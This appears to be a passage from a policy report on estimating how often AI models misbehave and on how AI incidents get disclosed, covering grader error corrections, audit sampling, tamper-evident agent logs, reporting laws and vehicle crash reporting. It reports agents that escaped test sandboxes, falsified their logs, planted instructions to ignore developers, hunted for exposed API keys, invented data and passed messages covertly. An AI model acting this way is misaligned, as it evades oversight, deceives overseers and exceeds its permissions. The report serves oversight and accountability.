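If a developer analyses 60% of requests (w) and finds a rate of 20 per 100,000, the overall rate is about 15 per 100,000 if the rate in unanalysed requests is one third of the analysed rate (k = 1/3), and 36 if it is three times the analysed rate (k = 3). Readers can do this calculation with their own k only if the developer publishes w. Developers should be able to calculate w even for requests whose text they don't store. OpenAI's API terms distinguish customer content from usage statistics, which OpenAI collects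 to operate the service, so it can count requests that it cannot read.

### What a clean sample can rule out

A developer may search a large sample and find nothing. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

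The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 100,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 per 100,000. A service handling 100 million conversations a week could still produce 3,000 cases a week without contradicting that result. To exclude rates above one in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million clean conversations.

The rule assumes that the grader never misses a case. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent, which is doubtful when a few people account for many of them. If 100,000 conversations came from 2,000 people and the behaviour depended almost entirely on who was talking, the sample would provide little more information than 2,000 independent observations, and the bound would be about 0.15%. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers from their data before using it, which protects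 users but makes it harder to check for clustering.

The bound of about 2.9 per 100,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 is more cautious than 3/n, which would give 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. Part of the difference comes from requiring 10 appearances instead of one. Another part comes from allowing for up to 10 different new behaviours and dividing the 5% risk of error among them, which is sensible when the behaviours aren't specified in advance.

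### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate combines real cases with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

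Suppose a grader flags 0.20% of a million conversations, or 2,000. If its specificity is 99.9%, about 1,000 of those flags are false alarms. The other 1,000 are real, and if the grader's sensitivity is 80%, there are about 1,250 real cases in total. The true rate is therefore about 0.125%. If the specificity is 99.8% instead, false alarms account for all 2,000 flags, and the estimate falls to zero.

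| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate when 0.20% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.250% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.125% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 0 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 0.167% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.100% |

When a behaviour is rare, a tiny error in specificity matters more than a large error in sensitivity. Very high specificity is also hard to measure directly. Reviewers would have to check about 96,000 harmless conversations to estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points.

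Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers find that half of the flags are correct, the true rate is 0.20% × 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.125% again. Checking 200 flags would estimate the share that are correct to within about 7 percentage points. The flagged rate also sets a minimum for specificity, since there can't be more false alarms than flags. GPT-5.4's observed rate for unsafe self-harm replies was 3.7 per 100,000, so the grader's specificity on that traffic must have been about 99.996% or better, apart from sampling error. Even with specificity that high, every flag could be false, and we can't infer from it how many cases the grader missed.

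Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a grader flags 0.20% of replies from each of two models, with a sensitivity of 80% for both. If its specificity is 99.9% on one model's replies and 99.85% on the other's, the true rates are 0.125% and 0.063%. This can happen even with one fixed grader, because a new model may write in a style that triggers more false alarms.

The error rates are also estimates, and they are very uncertain when the validation sample is small. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) dealt with this problem in *Where the Evidence Lives*, a study of Lita, a chatbot companion that they ran for a group of colleagues. They used a language model to judge whether pairs of entries in Lita's memory were redundant, and had two people label 100 of the pairs without seeing the model's verdicts. By the labellers' consensus, the model was right in 7 of the 17 pairs it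 judged redundant and wrong in 2 of the 41 it judged not redundant.

They drew 300 plausible values for each error rate from a probability distribution and repeated their analysis with each pair of values, rather than treating 7/17 as the exact share of correct positives. With so few labels, that share could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. A developer could do the same with its conversation graders and publish the resulting range.

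### Auditing flagged and unflagged conversations

Reviewers find more cases if they concentrate on suspicious conversations, but the raw share of cases in their sample is then a poor estimate of the share in all conversations. Suppose an automated filter flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and reviewers check 1,000 of the flagged ones at random and 1,000 of the others. Flagged conversations make up half of this sample but only 1% of all conversations.

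| Group | Conversations | Checked | Events found | Estimated events in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 |

The raw rate is 51 out of 2,000, or 2.55%. The developer corrects it by scaling each group up to its real size, which gives 1,490 events in a million conversations, or 0.149%. The corrected rate is about one-seventeenth of the raw rate.

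Two-thirds of that estimate comes from one conversation, because each flagged event represents 10 conversations while the single unflagged event represents 990. The 95% interval for the number of unflagged events runs from roughly 25 to 5,500, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.6%. The audit also provides very little information about how well the filter works. The filter could catch anywhere from 8% of all events, if 5,500 are unflagged, to 95%, if 25 are.

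More checks of flagged conversations would barely improve the estimate. If the rates in the two groups are as they appear, the most efficient split of 2,000 checks is about 130 flagged conversations and 1,870 others. A team whose job is to catch misuse would naturally check mostly flagged conversations. If the filter produces a score, the developer can also create a middle group of borderline cases. If the developer checks 1,000 of 40,000 borderline conversations, each event found there stands for 40, so missed events would distort the total less if most of them are borderline.

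This correction works only if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of selection, and retention rules can reduce that chance to zero. If the developer deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, a later researcher will find only the flagged ones and estimate a rate of 5%, about 34 times the true rate. A developer can avoid this by saving a random sample of unflagged conversations before the deletion date and recording the fraction saved.

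Some of OpenAI's API terms come close to this. Under its private-retention arrangement, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, although its staff generally cannot read them. It can also impose "Safety Retention" on particular customers to investigate severe risks, and then it keeps only what its classifiers flag. Those records may be enough for an investigation, but they can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

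### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many users and messages showed signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. These estimates are among the best-known rates that any developer has published from its logs.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
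| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The percentages are small, but at the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that April, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000. Some people appear in more than one row. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

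OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures substantially. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its graders there or in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out the same day. It also did not say whether the figures were raw flagged rates or already corrected, or whether they covered temporary chats and business accounts. Without this information, nobody outside the company can apply the corrections above.

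False alarms probably distort the figures for users more than those for messages. A person in a manic episode may send dozens of worrying messages, so real cases tend to be concentrated among fewer users, while false alarms would be scattered among many. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical user sends 20 messages a week and the grader wrongly flags one message in 29,000. If a single flag is enough to count a user, false alarms alone would flag about 0.07% of users, which is OpenAI's entire estimate for psychosis and mania, but would account for only about a third of its 0.01% estimate for messages. OpenAI does not explain how it gets from messages to users, and it may require stronger evidence than one flag.

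OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether users showed signs of illness, so their agreement rate can't supply that missing information. The rate is relevant to OpenAI's claims about better replies, but it is not especially high, since two people who each called a random half of the replies desirable would agree 50% of the time.

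OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence that replies had improved. The table shows the estimated reduction in bad replies on each.

| Subject | Automated grading of hard test cases | Automated estimates from real use | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

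The test-case reductions are calculated from OpenAI's published scores. In the first row, for example, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of bad ones fell from 73% to 8%. The first two columns compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, but the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, so their results are not a direct check on those columns.

The hard test cases probably exaggerate the improvement. According to the addendum, OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. If two equally good models each fail 10% of the time, at random, and a developer collects only the old model's failures, the old model will score 0% on them and the new one 90%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect would be smaller. The estimates from real use avoid this problem, but they depend on the grader's accuracy,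 which is unpublished.

Combining these figures with later ones can also mislead. Williams and colleagues found that 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. OpenAI had earlier estimated that 10 in every 100,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The ratio of the two, about half, is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT makes matters worse, because the figures come from different models, months, graders and perhaps kinds of traffic. OpenAI said that its future measurements might not be comparable with the 2025 ones because its methods would change. The 2025 figures are good evidence that such conversations occur in large numbers, but they give little indication of exactly how many occur or whether they are becoming more common.

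### Logs of what agents do

A transcript of what the user and the model wrote may not be enough to identify a failure. One category that Williams and colleagues tracked, fabricated facts, covers replies that present something as true when the model's private reasoning indicates otherwise. Reviewers can't identify these replies from a log that omits the reasoning. For an agent, the log also needs to record what its tools did, since the agent's description may be wrong.

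The Lita study shows that a system's self-description can differ from its behaviour without anyone noticing. In two of the chatbot's three memory layers, the step that combined new observations with old ones had never run, because the code compared entries by splitting them at spaces, which the Japanese text did not contain. Lita nevertheless described itself as changing through its conversations, and its nine users rated its memory at or above the midpoint of the scale. Ikeda and Ishikawa discovered the fault only by checking the source code and the record of what the system had written to memory.

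An agent with access to a computer may also be able to change its own log. It could do this deliberately, to hide something, or by accident, for example by deleting a folder to free up space. A log stored where the agent can write is therefore weaker evidence than one kept separately. Ideally, the software that carries out the agent's commands records each one as it happens and sends the record to a system the agent has no password for.

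Developers can make tampering easier to detect by storing a hash of the previous entry in each new log entry. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An agent that could rewrite the whole file could also recalculate all the hashes, so the developer needs to store the most recent hash somewhere else. Comparing the log with an independent record, such as a cloud provider's list of network connections, can reveal actions that were never logged. A missing entry doesn't prove tampering, because software faults and full disks can also cause data loss.

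Storing the log where the agent can't reach it doesn't protect it from the developer, who usually controls both systems. An outsider who needs to rule out later editing would want the log's hashes deposited with a third party at the time of the events.

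## How an event becomes a published incident report

Outsiders may not learn of an event even when a log records it perfectly. Someone at the company has to notice the event, treat it as an incident and pass it on, and then managers and lawyers decide whom to tell. Developers have mostly made these decisions case by case. The laws that now require reports cover only very serious events.

### From detection to publication

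Detection can take months. Fried and Sabin report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026) that in October and again in January, OpenAI models uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking the user. In one case, a model asked to list large lakes and give a source uploaded its own answer so that it could cite it. OpenAI discovered this on May 25, according to Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Sometimes the victim notices first. Hugging Face detected and stopped an attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

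Whether the company then recognises the event as an incident depends on its definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. Some strange behaviour is hard to classify under such a definition. For example, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

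Companies also record failures under other names. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, calls user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws "incident analogues" in his *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Inside a company, these can serve much the same purpose as incident reports, but the company may never count a failure as an incident if staff file it as a bug.

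Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, set out on September 16, any employee may flag an incident. The safety and alignment teams investigate what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, then decide whether to publish. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separately lets staff raise safety concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation.

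All of these routes lead to people inside OpenAI. California law also gives whistleblower protection to employees who believe in good faith that a large developer has created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the state's AI safety law. This protection is less useful to someone worried about a smaller event, such as the one on the wiki.

Lawyers consider what the company must report and how a written account could hurt it in court. OpenAI says that legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay publication of a case's details. Responsible disclosure means giving the owner of faulty software time to fix it before publicising the fault.

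A company may then notify a regulator, the victim or other developers without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, which can include informal briefings to government. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how the developers use this agreement in practice. An event shared this way need not appear in any public count.

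OpenAI sorts the cases it decides to publish into three tracks. It aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which often involve third parties, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone onto this third track, so its most serious case so far would have had no publication deadline.

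### Legal thresholds and deadlines

California, the European Union and New York have each set rules for developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for these reports. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
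|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Act's duty has applied since August 2025 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and national authorities |
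| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | State authorities |

The EU reporting periods start when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved. California's start at discovery, according to the statute text on the legal site Counsel Stack. A company that takes seven months to find an event therefore has as long to report it as one that finds it the same day. A short deadline does little to speed up reporting if the company has weak monitoring.

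California's threshold is more restrictive than its deadline. As enacted, SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to elicit such deception.

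A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, treats it as the law's central concept.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published on September 18, uses this as its main example of a gap in the law. But OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, so an event can appear in one government's records but not another's without the company breaking either's rules.

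According to KQED, the law did not apply because the breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and because it happened during a safety evaluation. The first reason is stronger, since the exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth category and covers tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so the fourth category arguably applied. But that category also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to assess.

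Other rules keep most of the resulting information from the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. EU reports also go to the authorities, not the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes.

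If California's first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none, whether the threshold excluded them or whether companies failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Large developers that break the reporting rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

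### Near misses and internal use

GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that the public learned of recent breaches from independent researchers, breached companies, government testers and voluntary disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. A breach that causes little damage can reveal the same weakness as one that causes a great deal, because the damage may depend on luck, such as which server the agent reached.

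California already partly covers internal use. Its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model, and large developers must send the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from such use. The harm threshold excludes more events than any rule about where they happened. Extending reporting rules to internal use but not to near misses would therefore change little in California, and the Hugging Face breach would probably still have fallen below the threshold.

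It is hard to decide which near misses should count. An agent that tries a forbidden command and fails could arguably have caused harm, but if companies reported 30,000 such attempts a year and an official spent one hour on each, reading them would take about 15 full-time staff. A narrower rule could cover cases in which a model reached a system outside the developer's control or disabled a safeguard, whether or not damage followed. That rule would have included the Hugging Face breach and excluded most failed attempts. It would also have included the wiki posts, although they appear to have caused little harm.

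GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The rules matter because a company usually learns that an event was important after it has happened. If a company deletes logs after 30 days and discovers an October event in May, the logs from October are gone.

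### How long disclosure has taken

The table compares events from 2026, except the first upload, which was in October 2025. "Test" includes training. A dash marks an unclear date or setting.

| Event | Setting | Happened | Company discovered it | Notification | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to public sites | Test | October and January | May 25 | — | September 16 |
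| OpenAI models leave themselves instructions to hide mistakes | Test | During GPT-5.6 training | July 9 | — | September 16 |
| OpenAI model writes unrelated instructions into its summaries | Test | — | August 9 | — | September 16 |
| OpenAI agents post on the German wiki | — | May | — | — | September 4, through outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal | — | June 18 | August | September 10 | Late September |
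| Anthropic models breach outside organisations | Test | From April | In a retrospective review | — | July 30 |
| Google incident | — | May | — | — | September, after a press report |

OpenAI published the first three cases 114, 69 and 38 days after discovering them. Its new targets of six and 12 business days would be much faster for simple cases. But if OpenAI starts counting only when staff assign a case to a track, the targets won't cover the time before that. Financial Express gives May 25 as the discovery date for at least three of OpenAI's cases, which suggests that OpenAI found them in one review of old records rather than as they happened.

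In the Medicare case, which involved a portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, 84 days passed between the event and the notification, so dating the incident by its publication would place a June event in late September. OpenAI said its six reports of September 16 covered behaviour it had observed in the last six months, but one of the events was 11 months old. Counts by month of publication are therefore poor evidence that a model has become better or worse, and a company that searches its old logs can appear to have a sudden rise in incidents.

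Disclosure by one company may also prompt others to look for incidents of their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breaches days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic's breaches had begun in April, during misconfigured tests, and it might not have found them without reviewing old records.

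### Six reports and tens of thousands of incidents

OpenAI's six reports describe models that tried to hide their actions or exceeded their permissions. One unreleased model, related to Astra, wrote instructions into the summaries it used to continue long tasks, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed API keys, which work like passwords. When it could not find the earnings figures it needed, it invented them. In a third case, models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board.

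All six cases come from training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. They show that the behaviours occur, but not that customers have encountered them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports OpenAI's warning that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. An event can qualify for publication without causing harm or being part of a pattern, but OpenAI's staff choose the cases and don't publish every strange output. A single report can consist of 27 altered summaries.

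Ten days later, Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In some, models bypassed guardrails, escaped their test environments, hijacked websites or tried to get round monitoring. Mills's unnamed sources said that the incidents happened both in internal tests and in the real world, and that most had caused no known harm.

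Even if the total is 30,000, dividing OpenAI's six published incidents by it wouldn't give the share of incidents that OpenAI publishes, because the two numbers count different things. The larger number covers at least two companies and includes both failed and successful attempts. It comes from investigations that were still under way, and the sources expected it to grow. Its only published definition is steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Because the sources are unnamed, readers can't judge what they had access to or ask whether they counted a run with five forbidden actions as one incident or five.

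A bigger problem is that some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Mills cites a test from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model could not solve without escaping its sandbox (an isolated test environment). It tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts and 2 million would produce 30,000, even if no customer ever saw one.

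Mills similarly notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The report is still a sign that the published cases are a small selection, since its sources said many incidents had not yet become public. But it doesn't give the share of events that came from real use or how much use produced them, and both are needed to calculate a rate for deployed systems. The sources' account would be much more informative if the companies split the total by setting and severity, and separated attempts from successes.

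Later coverage by Common Dreams and Mother Jones added no independent evidence for the number, so both articles rest on the same unnamed sources as the Axios story. Common Dreams put the number in the headline of *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) the next day. Mother Jones attributed it to Axios but described the behaviour as something the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, which leaves out the real-world cases.

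OpenAI has disclosed more events since it announced the framework. By September 25, it had acknowledged that its agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It did not consider the government cases to be breaches. It is unclear whether any of these disclosures went through the new tracks, and OpenAI does not appear to have published another set of reports like the first six by early October. A case that was ready on September 16 would have been due by September 24, and one that needed a minor investigation by October 2. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met these targets because they don't know when staff flagged or classified each case.

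### Reasons to disclose or stay silent

McGregor thinks legal liability is a large part of why companies don't contribute incidents to shared databases. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant internal documents, a process called discovery. A detailed account of what went wrong helps engineers prevent a repeat, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that the company's product caused harm. He points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

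He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it could also leave outsiders with less evidence, because a requirement to add a permission check need not mention the files an agent deleted before the check existed.

Publicity has other drawbacks. After the Hugging Face breach became public, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. Disclosure can also worry customers and investors. But Financial Express describes OpenAI's transparency drive as an effort to lay the groundwork for its delayed stock-market listing, so investors may reward disclosure too.

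A simple model helps to explain when penalties are likely to work. Suppose that disclosing an event would cost a company L in legal claims and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a chance q that someone else exposes the event, in which case the company pays L plus a penalty P for concealing it. Silence has an expected cost of q × (L + P), so disclosure is cheaper when

P > L × (1 − q) / q

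If L is $20 million and the chance of exposure is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $80 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. If the chance of exposure is 95%, a penalty of about $1.05 million is enough. The model leaves out conscience and assumes that, apart from the penalty, exposure costs no more than disclosure, but it suggests that outside detection can matter more than a larger fine. Hugging Face and the researchers who studied the wiki both made it riskier for OpenAI to stay silent about similar events.

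Developers may also disclose to gain trust and influence over policy. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that he hoped the company's voluntary framework would inform shared standards and regulations. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but in August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. A company that publishes first may shape the definitions that later bind everyone. That gives it an honest reason to be open, but also a reason to prefer definitions that suit its own record.

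### What companies tell investors

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether known AI incidents appeared in the reports that US-listed companies file with the SEC. They started with 1,389 events in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched event, they searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events (Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K) that the company filed in the following 12 months.

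| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A directly related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row is 0.4% to 3.3%. The general language was often only loosely relevant, and it matched both the technology and the harm for 84 of the 278 incidents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which examined more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the disclosures were generic.

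The companies did not necessarily break the rules by making so few specific disclosures. Under US securities law, disclosure generally depends on whether information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and size. A 5% chance of a $100 million loss has an expected cost of $5 million, which could matter greatly to a small company but hardly at all to Alphabet. Two of the cases disclosed in filings had large financial effects, of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

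The study's figures fit this explanation. The five companies with the most incidents, all of them large, account for 254 of the 307 incidents and three of the seven disclosures in the first two rows, a rate of 1.2%. The other companies account for 53 incidents and four disclosures, a rate of 7.5%. Seven cases are too few to say much about why the rates differ.

Since 2023, a more specific rule has required listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. No comparable US rule for AI incidents applied during the study period. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI-specific risks to the existing filings. The cybersecurity rule might already require a listed company to report a break-in by another company's AI agent if the damage is material.

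Chincholikar and Chawla's search method appears sound. They read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the last two rows and found no missed disclosures, which puts the likely miss rate below about 7%. But the 4 in 307 figure covers only incidents that had attracted enough public attention to enter the database. It also leaves out press releases, company blogs and system cards, where an AI developer would be more likely to describe a failure. The study excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies. If OpenAI were listed, its filings would probably include its largest incidents and few of the others.

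### Safe harbours

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly proposes that companies not face legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. McGregor credits aviation's safety record partly to a culture in which people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repeat rather than punish them.

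A safe harbour could protect negligent companies. In the example above, suppose the legal protection reduces the cost of disclosure from $20 million to $3 million. With a penalty of $1 million, silence still has an expected cost of $4.2 million, so the company reports. But if the saving is compensation that victims would otherwise have received, the victims have paid for the extra information. Companies might also take fewer precautions if they knew a prompt report would remove most of the consequences.

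The strength of this objection depends on what the law protects. A broad safe harbour would bar lawsuits over the incident itself, and the objection seems right there. A narrower one would bar plaintiffs and regulators from using the report as evidence, but they could still use the company's logs, emails and witnesses to prove negligence and hold it liable. The narrower protection gives companies less reason to report, because a public report can still alert victims to a claim they didn't know they had.

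US aviation already gives pilots who report safety problems limited protection from penalties. They can report confidentially to a programme that NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A similar waiver for AI developers could exclude deliberate concealment and repeated failures that the company had already promised to fix. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot is usually an individual reporting a mistake, while an AI developer also decides how much to spend on preventing the next one.

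GovAI's other recommendations would make a narrow safe harbour more defensible. If developers had to preserve specified data, courts could judge negligence from the original logs without the protected report. Independent investigators could check whether the report was complete, and follow-up inspections could confirm that the developer had fixed the fault. IAPS also suggests a deposit that developers would pay before joining a scheme and get back gradually if they took part in good faith, which would reward candour without taking away anyone's right to sue.

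A pilot is a sensible way to start, because nobody has yet shown how AI developers would respond to such protection. Its success would be hard to judge from the number of reports alone. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other industries showing that confidential or non-punitive channels substantially affected recorded incident rates, so a rise in reports need not mean a rise in incidents.

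## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal government. A crash usually leaves records that the company did not write, such as a police report, the other driver's insurance claim, or video from cameras in the car or on the street. Outsiders can therefore sometimes check whether a company's report is accurate and work out how often such crashes happen per mile driven, which they can rarely do for incidents involving chatbots.

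### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, sets the federal rules for reporting these crashes. It issued its first Standing General Order on them in June 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA still described the five-day and monthly reports discussed below as required.

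The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving under at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but a person must pay attention throughout.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
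| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |

A company must report a crash if the vehicle's automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver had taken over by the time of the crash. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash. California's AI law, by contrast, leaves the developer to judge whether some events show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

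The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash. Under NHTSA's definition, a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it.

The companies fill in the reports themselves, and NHTSA acknowledges several limits, which Lin and colleagues summarise. Early information may be incomplete or unverified, two companies may report the same crash, and the reports do not include mileage. Companies also differ in how much they can find out about crashes, so a carmaker that automatically receives data from its cars can look worse than one that relies on complaints.

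On its crash-data page, NHTSA adds that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa, under earlier versions of the order. Since June 2025, carmakers also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash that led only to a tow, so a fall in reports after that date could come from the new rule.

California has also collected records of disengagements, in which a test vehicle leaves automated mode, for example because its driver takes over. Companies testing on the state's public roads reported their disengagements and mileage to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Lin and colleagues explain that the DMV treats these reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies. The reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and commercial services came under separate requirements. California has since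 adopted rules that extend safety reporting beyond disengagements, which makes comparisons between reports from before and after the change unreliable.

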